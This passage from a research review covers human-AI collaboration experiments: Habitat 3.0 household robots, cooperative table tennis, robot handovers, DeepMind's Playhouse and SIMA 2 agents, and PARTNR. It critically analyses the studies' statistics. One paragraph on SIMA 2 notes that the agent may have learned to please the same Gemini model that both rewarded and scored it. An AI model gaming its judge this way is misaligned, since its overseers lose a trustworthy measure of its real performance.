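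The three-script robot did more of the work but seems to have saved people less time. If people's time had fallen in proportion to the number of objects they no longer had to carry, they would have needed about 800 steps with the single-partner robot and 700 with the three-script robot. They actually needed 937 and 1,015. Some of the extra time is unavoidable, because a person who finishes first may have to wait for the robot. The three-script robot may also have been harder to predict. It had learned to wait and see what its partner would do, while the single-partner robot had learned to go for one object, much as the NestRL agent learned to choose its salad first. The researchers did not test this explanation.

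### Did the simulation put the robots in the right order?

Puig and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated partners can indicate which robots will do better with people. The version of *Habitat 3.0* published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, makes the same claim in its abstract. If the claim holds, researchers could compare many robots in simulation and test only the best ones with people.

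The table compares the two robots in both tests. "Simulation" means the group of ten test avatars.

| | Single-partner robot: simulation | Three-script robot: simulation | Single-partner robot: people | Three-script robot: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative efficiency | 106 | 102 | 134 | 123 |
| Robot's share of the objects | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Rounds with a collision | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |
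| Success | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |

The claim rests on relative efficiency and the robot's share, which put the two robots in the same order in simulation and with people. But with only two robots, the orders would match by chance half the time. The order for efficiency is also uncertain in both tests. In simulation, the single-partner robot led by four points, while its score varied by about ±34. With people, it led by 78 steps, just short of statistical significance (p = .053). The single-partner robot may well be faster with people, but the study is too small to confirm it.

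The evidence on the robot's share is better because the 95% confidence intervals with people do not overlap. They were 33% to 39% for the single-partner robot and 41% to 46% for the three-script robot. The simulation predicted this difference almost exactly, but it overestimated both shares by about nine points.

The other two measures don't support the claim. The single-partner robot collided more often in simulation, but the two robots had nearly the same collision rate with human partners. Success rate showed the clearest difference between the robots in simulation but no difference with human partners. Choosing a robot by its success rate in simulation would have favored the three-script robot, which was probably slower with human partners.

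Scores with familiar partners also ranked the robots correctly on efficiency, with a much wider margin, 159 to 119. One plausible reason is that a person who sees which object the robot wants and takes the other one is behaving like the partner the robot trained with. Many partners in the test group would not do this, so scores with that group may have reflected a weakness that people mostly compensated for. This is only a possibility, since the comparison covers just two robots. The robot trained with one script had the highest efficiency with the test group, but no person played with it.

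### What a keyboard leaves out

The time savings probably overstate how much these robots would help in a real house. Steering an avatar with a keyboard is slower than walking through a room and picking something up, and a person who is slow alone has more to gain from a helper. The robots also had abilities that no physical robot has. Puig and colleagues do not say whether the robots used perfect or learned skills with people, but their shares of 36% and 44% suggest perfect ones. With learned skills, the robot had moved only 12% of the objects in simulation.

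On-screen markers showed people the way to the objects. The simulated avatars had no markers, so the two kinds of partner had different information. People and robots could not talk to each other, and the avatar could only walk, reach and carry. The task did not include opening cupboards or looking for lost objects. People can also control the avatar with a virtual-reality headset, which would make looking and reaching more natural, but the study did not use one.

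The researchers did not survey participants about whether they minded the collisions, which happened in about one round in eight. In a home, collisions that frequent could make someone stop using the robot, even if it saved time.

A more efficient robot can also be less safe. When the researchers trained a robot without the four small moves, it could no longer back away or turn aside for its partner. With the test group, its success rose from 72% to 77% and its relative efficiency from 102 to 112, because it spent no time making way, but its collision rate roughly doubled, from 17% to 33%. People who played Overcooked with agents that blocked their path found the blocking especially annoying, so a robot with better scores in the house could easily be a worse partner.

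### Later work on the platform

Puig and colleagues introduced a second task, social navigation, in which a robot has to find an avatar and then follow it at a distance of one to two metres. Their trained robot found the avatar in 97% of rounds and learned to back up and make way in narrow places. It still collided with the avatar in 51% of rounds, about as often as a hand-programmed robot with a map of the house (52%).

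Other researchers have tried to make the robot better at reading people's movements. *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (2024) gives a robot the person's full path during the first part of training, then trains it to rely on its own recent movements and observations instead. *Robots Ask the Way* (2026) puts several avatars in the same house. The robot has to find one of them and can ask the others for directions. Each avatar has a 25% chance of ignoring the robot for a whole round, and may then walk into it if the robot does not move out of the way. The original avatar in this task also walked to randomly chosen points without reacting to the robot.

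Other studies have made the simulated people more varied. *COOPERA* (2025) gives ten simulated people their own personalities and habits and has a robot help them over several days, so it can learn what each one tends to want. The researchers compared the simulated people's intentions with those of real participants over multiple days. *PACT* (2026) uses the same kind of simulated people to train a robot to decide when to ask a question and when to act, and relies on the earlier comparison instead of a new test with people. Realistic intentions are useful for a robot that has to guess what someone wants next, but they don't ensure that a simulated person will step aside or take over a job the robot left undone, which made the difference in the test with 30 people.

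Tests with people in simulated homes remain less common. *Demonstrating HumanTHOR* (2024) describes a preliminary study in a different simulator, in which a robot sharing a workspace with people again improved the team's performance. But in PARTNR, a later set of household tasks in Habitat 3.0, robots run by language models slowed people down.

In 2023, Meta planned to move its trained models to physical robots. It has since stopped actively developing Habitat-Lab, the software library for training agents in the simulator, according to a notice reproduced in *habitat lab*, an entry in PreHub's software directory. The notice invites other developers to continue the work.

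## Physical robots: cooperative table tennis and handing over objects

People who work with an agent in a simulated kitchen or house sit safely at a keyboard, but a physical robot can pinch its partner's fingers. Its motors also respond late, and it makes errors when it uses cameras to locate objects.

A policy that worked in simulation can fail on such a robot for two reasons. The simulator may have been wrong about the motors, sensors or objects, which is the physics gap, or its model of the partner may have been wrong, which is the human-behaviour gap. With S again standing for the expected return of a pair, ρ for the simulated partner and h for a real person, the total loss is

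S(π, ρ; sim) − S(π, h; real) = [S(π, ρ; sim) − S(π, ρ; real)] + [S(π, ρ; real) − S(π, h; real)]

The first bracket is the physics gap and the second is the human-behaviour gap. Measuring them directly would require a machine that moves exactly like the simulated person, which researchers rarely have. They can still roughly estimate each gap by changing only the physics or only the model of the person. The human-behaviour gap can be negative, because people may help a robot in ways the simulated partner did not.

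### A circular problem in table tennis

In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm at Google to play cooperative table tennis with a person. The two players tried to keep the rally going for as long as possible.

In Overcooked, researchers could build simulated human partners from recordings of people playing with each other. In table tennis, how a person hits the ball depends on how the robot returned it, so useful recordings require a robot that can already rally. But training that robot in simulation requires a model of how people hit the ball to it. The table tennis researchers started with a crude model of the person, then improved the model and the robot in turn.

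First, a player hit balls across the table while the robot did nothing. The researchers fitted a model to these shots that consisted of just 16 numbers. Twelve were the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position and velocity in three dimensions, and four marked the edges of the area where it landed. The simulator drew shots at random from within these limits and calculated the ball's acceleration as

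a = g − K·|v|·v

where g is gravity, v is the ball's velocity and K is the effect of air resistance, about 0.14 per metre for a table tennis ball. At 6 metres per second, air resistance slows the ball about half as strongly as gravity pulls it down.

The robot trained on one shot at a time and earned reward for hitting the ball and landing it on the other side. The simulated person never hit the ball back. A robot that can return every simulated shot can rally indefinitely, provided those shots cover the ones that occur in a real rally.

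The robot then played with the person for about two hours while its policy kept learning, a step called fine-tuning. The researchers added the person's new shots to the recordings, refitted the 16 numbers and trained the policy further in simulation with the new model. They ran this loop three times with each player.

People hit the ball differently once the robot was hitting it back. One player's first shots all started within a strip 38 centimetres wide, which grew to 142 centimetres when the robot played. The same player's slowest shot travelled towards the robot at 2.2 metres per second, down from 4.1. The models changed much less between the second and third rounds, so the researchers judged three rounds to be enough.

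### Rallies with five players

Five amateurs took part: two beginners, two intermediate players and one advanced player. Four of them co-wrote the paper. The group was small because training and testing took about 20 hours per person.

Each player trained their own robot policy with the loop and, for comparison, a second one by plain fine-tuning, in which the robot trained once in simulation with the first ball model and then practised with the player for the same total time. The players tested the policies in random order without knowing which was which. The researchers reported only the longest 50 of up to 60 valid rallies per policy, so all the averages are probably somewhat high.

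Policies trained with the loop averaged 22 hits per rally, counting both players' hits, and the longest rally reached 150. The average was only about 9% higher than with plain fine-tuning, and the difference was not statistically significant. The loop made rallies about 70% longer for the beginners and about 175% longer for the intermediate players, but plain fine-tuning did far better with the advanced player.

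The paper's abstract reports gains of 70% to 175% for "80% of players", or four people. Without the advanced player, the loop's lead is large and statistically significant, but the researchers had no reason to exclude that player before seeing the result. They suggest that this player's robot had learned to hit fast returns with topspin. The player hit even faster topspin shots back, and the robot sent many of them off the end of the table. The simulator didn't model spin, so the robot could learn about it only during real play.

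Each policy then played with two of the people who had not trained it. Loop-trained policies kept rallies going about 70% as long with these new partners as with their own trainers, compared with about 30% for policies that had only been fine-tuned. Even the advanced player's loop-trained policy did better than the fine-tuned one with new partners. The advanced player and the fine-tuned robot may therefore have settled on a narrow set of shots that suited the two of them, much as agents develop private conventions in self-play. Abeyruwan and colleagues mention that an expert could lengthen rallies this way, but they did not think it was a problem with amateurs.

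These "new" partners came from the same group of five, and all of them had spent hours playing with a robot like this one. The test shows that the loop helps a policy work with someone other than its trainer, but it is weak evidence of how the robot would do with a member of the public.

### How much the model of the person mattered

To isolate the effect of the ball model, the researchers trained another policy in the same simulator but gave it a late version of the player's ball model from the start. This policy then got only 35% as much practice with the person as the one trained with the full loop, but did about as well for the beginners and intermediate players. The loop therefore seems to help mainly by producing a better model of the person, and someone who already had that model could skip most of the real play.

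A further test with one person compared several hand-written ball models, without fine-tuning. A very broad model, with shots of up to 35 metres per second, led to rallies about 40% shorter than the late fitted model did. This is consistent with the argument that preparing for every conceivable partner is worse than learning what people do. A narrower model, with shots of 3.5 to 8.5 metres per second, did about as well as the fitted one, which suggests that a good guess about people's shots may sometimes be enough.

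The difference between simulated and real physics was just as important. The policy failed completely on the real robot until the researchers added the system's delays to the simulation. The robot received the ball's position about 40 milliseconds late, in which time a ball moving at 6 metres per second travels 24 centimetres. Some of the difference remained even then. Each time the policy returned to simulation for more training, its rallies with the person became noticeably shorter until it had practised on the real table again, even though the model of the person had improved.

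### Taking an object from someone's hand

A handover is slower than a rally, but the robot has to close its gripper a few centimetres from someone's fingers. In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds*, Christen, Hilliges and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to take household objects, such as scissors and a banana, from a person. The robot observes a cloud of points in space, each labelled as hand or object.

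The simulated person is only a hand, which replays movements recorded from real people. It picks up an object, holds it out and does not react to the robot. In the first stage of training, the robot starts moving only after the hand has stopped, so a planning program can demonstrate good grasps. In the second stage, the hand and robot move together. The planner can't handle a moving hand, so the robot learns from a frozen copy of the first-stage policy instead. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it takes the object to the right place without dropping it or touching the hand, and 0 otherwise.

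The researchers tested the policy in simulation under several conditions. In the table, the hand stops before the robot starts.

| Test condition | Success | Object dropped | Robot touched the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75% | 13% | 9% |
| Movements of people not used in training | 75% | 13% | 5% |
| A different physics simulator | 44% | 41% | 9% |
| Realistic camera noise | 59% | 20% | 13% |

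Replacing the recorded people did not change the success rate, but replacing the physics simulator lowered it by 31 percentage points. Nearly all the extra failures were dropped objects, while the robot touched the hand about as often as before. The robot failed partly because it grasped at the wrong moment. When the researchers made it grasp after a fixed time instead, the success rate with the new simulator rose to 54%.

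For this robot, errors in the simulated physics therefore seem to matter more than differences between people. But the test used recordings of new people, so it varied how people move their hands and left out how they respond to a robot, which can only be observed with people in the room.

### How people helped, and how they felt

Two people first handed the robot ten objects, with six prescribed poses per object. The robot succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts with each person. Six other people then handed over the same objects however they liked, and the success rate rose to 88.9%. An older policy, which had learned to grasp objects that nobody was holding, succeeded in 80.0% of attempts with the same six people.

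Christen and colleagues noticed that people often adjusted the object at the last moment to help the robot grasp it. As in the simulated houses, people helped in ways that the simulated partners had not. This may only partly explain the higher success rate, because the six people may also have chosen easy poses, whereas some of the prescribed ones were deliberately awkward. In the most ordinary prescribed pose for each object, the robot had succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts (90%).

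On a five-point agreement scale, the six people rated the new robot higher than the older policy for holding objects stably (an average of 4.0 against 3.3) but lower for how safe they felt while it moved (3.2 against 4.0). They also thought it more likely to pinch their hand. One person wrote that it "may be too close to my finger", and several felt that it pushed too hard. Six people are too few to settle which robot felt safer, but the complaints are consistent with the robot's training, in which it lost its reward if it touched the hand but not if it stopped just short of the fingers.

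### Better simulated hands

Recording hand movements is slow, so later studies have generated them. *SynH2R* (Christen, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used a program to create grasps and handovers for 1,175 training objects. In simulation, a policy trained on these movements performed as well as the earlier policy on recorded human movements. With new objects, it succeeded in 56% of handovers, compared with 43% for the earlier policy.

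Eight people then tried both policies on a real robot and guessed which one they were using. They guessed correctly 60 times out of 80, and three of them were right every time, which is very unlikely by chance. They could often tell the policies apart, apparently because one approached with a slight tilt to the left, though this doesn't mean they minded the difference. The researchers nevertheless conclude that people did not recognise any significant differences. Both policies succeeded in at least 90% of the handovers reported, although the printed totals of 50 per policy do not match the number of trials described.

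Success rates also vary a great deal between laboratories. For *GenH2R* (2024), another team retested the 2023 policy with six people. It succeeded in 56.7% of simple handovers and 33.3% of those with long, quick movements, compared with 88.9% in the original study. The team's new policy, trained with many more generated movements, reached 90% and 70%. The 2023 policy may have done worse in the retest because the robot setup, objects or instructions to participants were different, so only comparisons within one study are very informative.

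*MobileH2R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added a whole simulated body that responds to the robot. The simulated person moves around until the robot comes close or time runs out, then holds out the object. The robot, which can drive as well as reach, learned by imitating a planner that avoided collisions and approaches from behind. The researchers avoided reinforcement learning for safety reasons. They report an improvement of at least 15% in success rate over earlier methods, both in simulation and in the real world. One of those methods, GenH2R, was designed for a fixed arm, so the better model of the person probably explains only part of the improvement.

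### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

Physical tests with people are becoming more common. In at least eight studies from 2025 and 2026, a robot trained wholly or partly in simulation shared a task with a person. Most of these tests are very small, and the success rates are often based on five or ten attempts.

*HARP-Bench* (2026) comes closest to measuring the two gaps separately. A robot arm trained on simulated demonstrations without people succeeded in 40% of attempts at a real tabletop task when it worked alone. Its success rate fell to 13% when a person contributed to the task and to zero when a person interrupted. The physics was the same in all three tests, so the person's presence caused the further loss. Training with simulated people who contributed raised success with real contributors to 33%. Training with simulated interruptions did not help with real ones, perhaps because the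 exact timing of the person's movements matters more when both reach for the same object.

A more realistic partner in training also appears to help when a robot and a person carry something together. *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a humanoid robot trained with a scripted partner to one trained with a partner that learned alongside it. When a person took the partner's place, the robot trained with the scripted partner got through narrow passages in 2 of 5 attempts, and the robot trained with the learning partner did so in all 5. With very long objects, they succeeded in 2 of 5 and 4 of 5 attempts, respectively. Both robots always succeeded at pushing an object.

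This repeats the Overcooked studies' comparison between training partners, but with a real load. The evidence is weak because there were so few attempts and the two robots also used different learning algorithms. The robots also received the person's position from motion-capture equipment, which removed some of the difficulty a robot would face in a home.

Some tests of collaborative robots involve less collaboration than they seem to. *COLA* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid to carry boxes and stretchers with a partner. In simulation, the partner was a moving support attached to the other end of the load. The robot used no cameras and inferred from the forces on its joints where the person wanted to go. In the user study, 23 participants watched videos online instead of carrying anything with the robot. They rated its smoothness at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for an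 ordinary walking policy.

In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid fetched a bottle that its partner had put down. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with a simulated humanoid partner, and the physical robot succeeded in 7 of 10 with a person. The person varied where and when they put the bottle down but did not have to coordinate with the robot after that.

Tasks with close physical contact may still need some real practice. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) describes a robot trained in simulation to help people stand up. The physical robot's arms moved towards the person but did not reliably get high enough. After the researchers added five real demonstrations, about six and a half minutes of data, the robot helped a participant to stand. *HRIBench* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining simulated and real data. A small robot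 arm trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts at collaborative tasks, while one trained on simulated interactions before the real demonstrations succeeded in 13.

Table tennis robots have also improved since 2022. The humanoid in *HITTER* (2025) kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person and returned smashes with 0.42 seconds to react. It can also rally with a copy of itself. The published tests do not compare its rally lengths with different people, so they do not show whether it copes better with unfamiliar partners than the 2022 robot did.

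## DeepMind's Playhouse: agents that carry out typed requests

DeepMind's Playhouse agents had to do whatever a person asked in typed English, such as fetching a toy or naming the colour of a chair. In the kitchen, house and robot experiments, researchers chose the task in advance and could usually write a program to score it. No program could reliably tell whether the Playhouse agents had succeeded, so people had to provide the examples and judge the results. Between 2020 and 2022, the agents' success rate with live human partners rose from 59% to 89%.

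### One player asks and the other acts

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, put two players in a simulated playroom with randomly placed toys and furniture. Each player controlled a robot that could move, look around and grab things. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "ask the other player to lift something", looked round the room and typed their own request or question. The other player, the solver, carried out the request or answered the question. There were 24 basic prompts, and some came with an extra instruction, such as to refer to objects by colour.

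The researchers recorded 610,608 of these games between people, about two years of play, with 320,144 different requests. In one game, the setter asked for the object next to the magenta table, apparently meaning a red aeroplane. The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table. The researchers counted this as a success, but a program written to check for the aeroplane would have counted it as a failure.

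The cooperation is fairly one-sided. After typing a request, the setter mostly watches, so the task tests whether an agent understands and carries out instructions. It is a much weaker test of whether two players can divide up work or stay out of each other's way, which was the main difficulty in Overcooked.

### Learning from recorded pairs

The playroom agent was first trained to imitate people, whereas the Overcooked researchers used imitations of people as training partners for their agent. An untrained agent almost never does what it is asked. If it succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, a person would have to watch about 1,000 attempts to find one to reward. Abramson and colleagues therefore wanted an agent that was already fairly competent before anyone gave it feedback.

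Behaviour cloning trained the agent to predict the human solver's next action from everything the solver had seen and read so far, by minimising

L = −E[ ∑ ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ) ], summed over the steps t

Here oₜ is the image and text at step t and aₜ is the action the person took. This method's weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake can take the agent somewhere no person went in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the loss in performance grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the loss.

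To reduce this problem, the researchers added a second network, a discriminator, which estimated the probability D that a short clip came from a human player. The agent then practised in the playroom and received the reward −ln(1 − D). It earned 2.3 for a clip rated 90% likely to be human and 0.1 for one rated 10% likely. The agent could therefore learn to return to situations that people normally reach. It also had to learn to tell whether an image and a request came from the same game, and which coloured objects were in view.

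People then watched recordings and judged whether each agent had done what the setter asked. The agent trained only by cloning succeeded in 20% of games. The extra tasks with images and words raised this to 37%, and the discriminator's reward raised it to 47%. During this practice, a copy of the agent played the setter, and its early requests were often impossible. When the researchers replaced it with replays of human setters in half of the games, success reached 57%. Human solvers succeeded in more than 90% of games.

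Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues described the next agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). They expanded the playroom into the Playhouse, which has several rooms, and recorded another 2.94 years of play. They dropped the discriminator and relied on cloning, the image-and-text matching task and a better network. The agent succeeded in just over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the human success rate. The abstract gives 75% as the agent's success rate, which does not match the results section.

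The agent needed examples to understand new words. It did not know what "clear the table" meant, for instance, but learned to clear surfaces from about an hour of human demonstrations.

### Rewards from marks of progress and error

An agent trained by imitation does not learn which of a person's actions mattered. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) therefore asked people to mark the moments when an agent made progress or a mistake. If the setter had asked the agent to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, a rater might mark picking up the roll as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative. Raters made about 14 marks on each five-minute recording, and 5.1 million in total on about three and a half years of recorded play.

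Researchers who train language models on human feedback often ask people to compare two answers to the same question. Two Playhouse sessions are hard to compare because their rooms, requests and conversations differ, so Abramson and colleagues treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same session. A positive mark means the rater prefers the situation after the mark to the one before it, and a negative mark means the opposite.

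A network called the reward model learns to give each moment a utility U, based on everything that has happened up to then. The probability that a person prefers the later moment t′ to the earlier moment t is modelled as

P(t′ preferred to t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(t′) − U(t)]))

The probability is 0.88 if the utility rises by 2 and 0.5 if it doesn't change. Training adjusts U to make the preferences people marked more probable. The researchers also created artificial failures by pairing a request from one session with the actions from another, which trained the reward model to take the request into account.

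The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Over a session, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the tissue roll therefore gains nothing overall, as long as the reward model lowers the utility after each drop by as much as it raised it after the pickup.

The agent started from the cloned policy and continued imitation learning alongside reinforcement learning. It needed far more practice than people could provide live, so the simulator recreated the starting room of a recorded session and replayed the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter could not answer the agent's questions or react to its actions.

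### Results with live partners

In the final test, people gave agents requests and questions in five-minute sessions and judged whether each attempt succeeded. The agent trained on human marks succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained only by imitation, and finished sooner.

| Agent | Training | Success with live partners | Share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
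| 2020 | Imitation, with a discriminator's reward | 59% | Less than two-thirds |
| 2021 | Imitation with more data and a better network | Just over 70% | 75% |
| 2022 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning from marks | 89% | 92–93% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the 2020 games lasted up to two minutes and other people judged them afterwards from recordings, while the later sessions took place in the larger Playhouse and the setters judged them. The comparison within the 2022 study is better evidence that the marks helped. In tests with replayed requests, the new agent also beat an imitation agent more than twice as large, so network size does not explain the gain.

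The gains were larger for moving objects than for answering questions. Abramson and colleagues warn that the method may produce short-sighted agents. Raters tend to judge what they can see at the moment, so an agent might learn to avoid a step that looks like a mistake but is needed for a later result, such as taking something apart to rebuild it.

The reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have marked, so people need to mark new behaviour as the agent improves. The researchers tried this with one kind of request, building a tower. They collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, trained a new agent on the marks, then collected 66,000 sessions with the new agent and repeated the process. Each round improved the agent, and the second agent scored higher than human players in a replay test. A similar experiment with naming objects gave weaker results.

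### Judging agents without a live partner

Live testing is slow. Each agent played about 2,200 five-minute sessions, or roughly 183 hours. The scores are also hard to interpret, because people tend to give easier requests to less capable agents, which makes them look better than they are. In a second paper from 2022, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues examined whether three faster measures ranked agents in the same order as live human judgement.

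Prediction loss, the evaluation that takes the fewest resources, measures how well an agent predicts recorded human actions it has not trained on. It gives every action the same weight, although solvers do nothing most of the time and a single grasp can decide whether they succeed. In 2020, agents trained with the discriminator's reward predicted human actions worse than agents trained only by behavioral cloning, but carried out more requests. In 2021, agents whose training stopped at the lowest prediction loss did worse with people than agents that trained for longer.

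Scripted tasks use fixed requests, such as "put the duck near the bed", and a program checks the result. But the programmer has to decide how near is near enough, or whether "cyan" is an acceptable answer when the object is blue. In the 2021 study, correcting the rules for counting tasks changed scores by up to 30%. An agent can also become good at a few scripted tasks and little else. In the study with human marks, agents trained on the programs' rewards did well on the six scripted tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up. The poor results came from replayed requests, although the paper presents them as a failure in interaction with people.

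The third measure is the Standardised Test Suite, which the researchers built from 160 recorded interactions between people, ten in each of 16 categories. For each scenario, the simulator recreates the room and replays the beginning of the interaction, while the agent sees what the human solver saw but cannot act. At a chosen moment, usually around the time of the request, the agent takes over and acts for a fixed period. People then watch a recording of the agent's attempt and mark it as a success or failure. Each agent attempts every scenario ten times, making 1,600 attempts.

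The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and live judgement. A value of 1 means that both rank the agents in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation with live judgement | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.46 | None for each new agent |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | Writing and correcting the programs |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | Less than a sixth of the hours needed for live testing |

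The Standardised Test Suite did best, but the exact figures are uncertain because the comparison covered only about 19 agents, judging by the reported p-values. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.56 to 0.92 for the test suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks. Many of the agents were versions of one design, including some with much less training data and one that could not see. Ranking agents that differ this much is easier than choosing between two good ones.

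Because of the lower cost, the team could test 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer human judges. It tested more than 500 agents in all.

Comparisons with human players on this test need some care because the average person scored only about 73%, while experts could get close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that judges had marked as failures. In 25, the player had not tried to do the task, and in 41, the problem was in the judging, for example because the judge was strict or the answer was ambiguous. An agent that beats the average score may therefore just be more attentive than the average paid player. This also weakens the tower-building result, which came from the same kind of test.

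### What a replay misses

In the Standardised Test Suite, the setter stands still and says nothing once the agent takes over, because the original setter's later actions might not fit what the agent does. The test therefore can't include a real conversation, or a request that requires the setter to take an object from the agent. If an agent asks which of two red balls the setter means, it gets no answer and may fail for asking. A replayed setter is even less responsive than a human proxy, which can at least respond to what the agent does.

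The researchers considered splitting a conversation into single-turn tests. This would show whether an agent gives a sensible reply to a recorded conversation, but not whether it can recover from a misunderstanding it caused. They also suggested having a trained agent play the setter, which would make the result depend on how well that agent imitates people.

In 2020, the best agent scored 57% in replayed tests and 59% in live ones. The replayed tests left out two types of request, handing an object to the setter and doing two things in a row, because the recorded setter could not respond. The researchers suggest that the agent did slightly better live because people could move out of its way. The close match shows that replayed tests work when the person has nothing more to do after making the request, as with most Playhouse requests.

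Replays also hide delays, because an agent can take as long as it needs to respond. Many of the 2022 agents ran at about half of real-time speed, and the one with the best test score was too slow to play with people at all. The test suite also works only in a simulator that can restore an exact moment from a recording, so it can't be used with a physical robot.

### SIMA 2 and later agents

The Playhouse became one of the training environments for SIMA 2, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language model. According to the technical report *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the team also trained it to play commercial video games using only the image on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The agent can discuss a request, ask for clarification if it is ambiguous, and report back when it has finished.

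Much of SIMA 2's training resembles the earlier work. The agent first learned from recordings of people, including pairs in which one person gave instructions and the other played. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a program's check of each result rather than on human marks. The 2022 agents that were trained on scripted rewards coped badly with requests that people made up. SIMA 2 practised a much wider range of tasks, many of them suggested by people exploring the games, and its language model already understood varied wording. Both differences should help, but the SIMA Team did not test their effect by comparing how well the agent did with live partners.

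According to SiliconANGLE (2025), SIMA 2 completed 65% of its test tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. In this benchmark, each agent received a written instruction, and either a program checked the result or five people judged a video of it. The human players did the same tasks on their own. They often ran out of time because some tasks allowed only three seconds, which partly explains the small gap between SIMA 2 and people.

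SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above its predecessor's in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. On their first attempts, people new to these games succeeded in about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team cautions against reading much into comparisons with people, who more often ran out of time, while the agent more often searched in the wrong places.

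SIMA 2 can also practise without human judges. One Gemini model sets it tasks and another scores videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter, and after several rounds of practice it succeeded at all of them. But the same model provided both the reward and these scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly. An automatic judge can be much less reliable with agents than with people. The 2020 team trained one that distinguished success from failure with 82% accuracy in human games but only 62% in games by its best agent, where guessing would give 50%.

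The closest thing to a test with a live partner was demonstrations in which the researchers gave SIMA 2 instructions. They guided it through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a game it had never seen. In ASKA, the version that had practised on its own built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2. These sessions show that a person can direct the agent through a long series of steps, but they don't measure how often an ordinary player would succeed.

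Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes working with the agent as "more like collaborating with a companion" than giving it commands. This is the developers' impression, and no player ratings support it. The Playhouse studies also did not measure whether talking to an agent made people trust it more.

SIMA 2 was still DeepMind's main agent of this kind in August 2026, when *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described plans to study agents in the space game EVE Online. The research starts in an offline copy of the game, away from live players, then moves to a related game, EVE Frontier, to study how people and agents get along in a shared world. Moufarek and Bolton report no results with human partners yet.

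Later agents are much better at working together on long tasks. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe four agents that divided up the work through the game's chat and a shared memory, and defeated the final dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters. All four ran on the same model, and no person played on the team.

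## PARTNR: when a language-model robot slows people down

A language model can also plan for a household robot that shares a written task with a person. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2025) tested two such robots with 129 people in simulated homes. On one set of 1,000 tasks, people took longer with either robot than alone. On a second set, they were faster with the better robot than alone, although the paper describes a slowdown on both sets.

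### Chores in plain language

PARTNR is a collection of 100,000 household tasks for Habitat 3.0, the simulator in which people and robots had earlier tidied away two objects. Each task is a written request. Some requests let the players divide the work as they like. Others specify where things go, such as putting books next to each other on a shelf, or the order of the steps, such as clearing the candles off the dining table before bringing the plates. Some also require washing, filling, pouring or switching things on, which only the human figure can do.

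A small program checks whether each task succeeded. Suppose the request is to put two toys in the toy box and then set two plants side by side on the shelf. The program checks five conditions (each toy in the box, each plant on the shelf, and the plants next to each other) and whether the toys came first. The task succeeds only if it passes all these checks. The average task has 4.7 conditions.

A language model wrote the first drafts of the tasks. The drafts often required objects or rooms that the house did not contain, and the researchers discarded or edited about 90% of them. They then had the model adapt 1,000 corrected tasks to other houses. About 83% of the adapted tasks had both a workable request and a correct checking program, so people checked every task in the validation and test sets.

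### A planner that reads a map

As in the two-object study, a planner chooses a skill and a separate program carries it out. Here the planner is a language model that works from a text map, not images. The map lists the rooms, the furniture in each room and the objects on each piece of furniture. It usually starts with only rooms and furniture, and objects appear on it once a player has seen them.

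At each planning step, the model receives the request, the map and the earlier actions. It writes a line or two of reasoning and picks a skill, such as exploring a room, walking to a table or picking up a cup. The software accepts only objects on the map, so the model can't send the robot to fetch a cup it has made up. When the skill ends, the model receives the result, success or failure, and plans again. The round ends when both players declare the task done or reach a limit on steps or planning calls.

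Before involving people, the researchers had Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, control both the robot and a simulated person. In one version, a single planner chose actions for both. In another, each had its own planner. The robot's map still included what its partner saw, but its planner did not have access to the partner's plans.

| Who plans | Steps, objects hidden at first | Steps, objects on the map from the start | Wasted actions, objects hidden |
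|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 2,519 | 1,590 | 5% |
| One planner for both bodies | 2,298 | 1,347 | 4% |
| A separate planner for each body | 3,295 | 1,916 | 21% |

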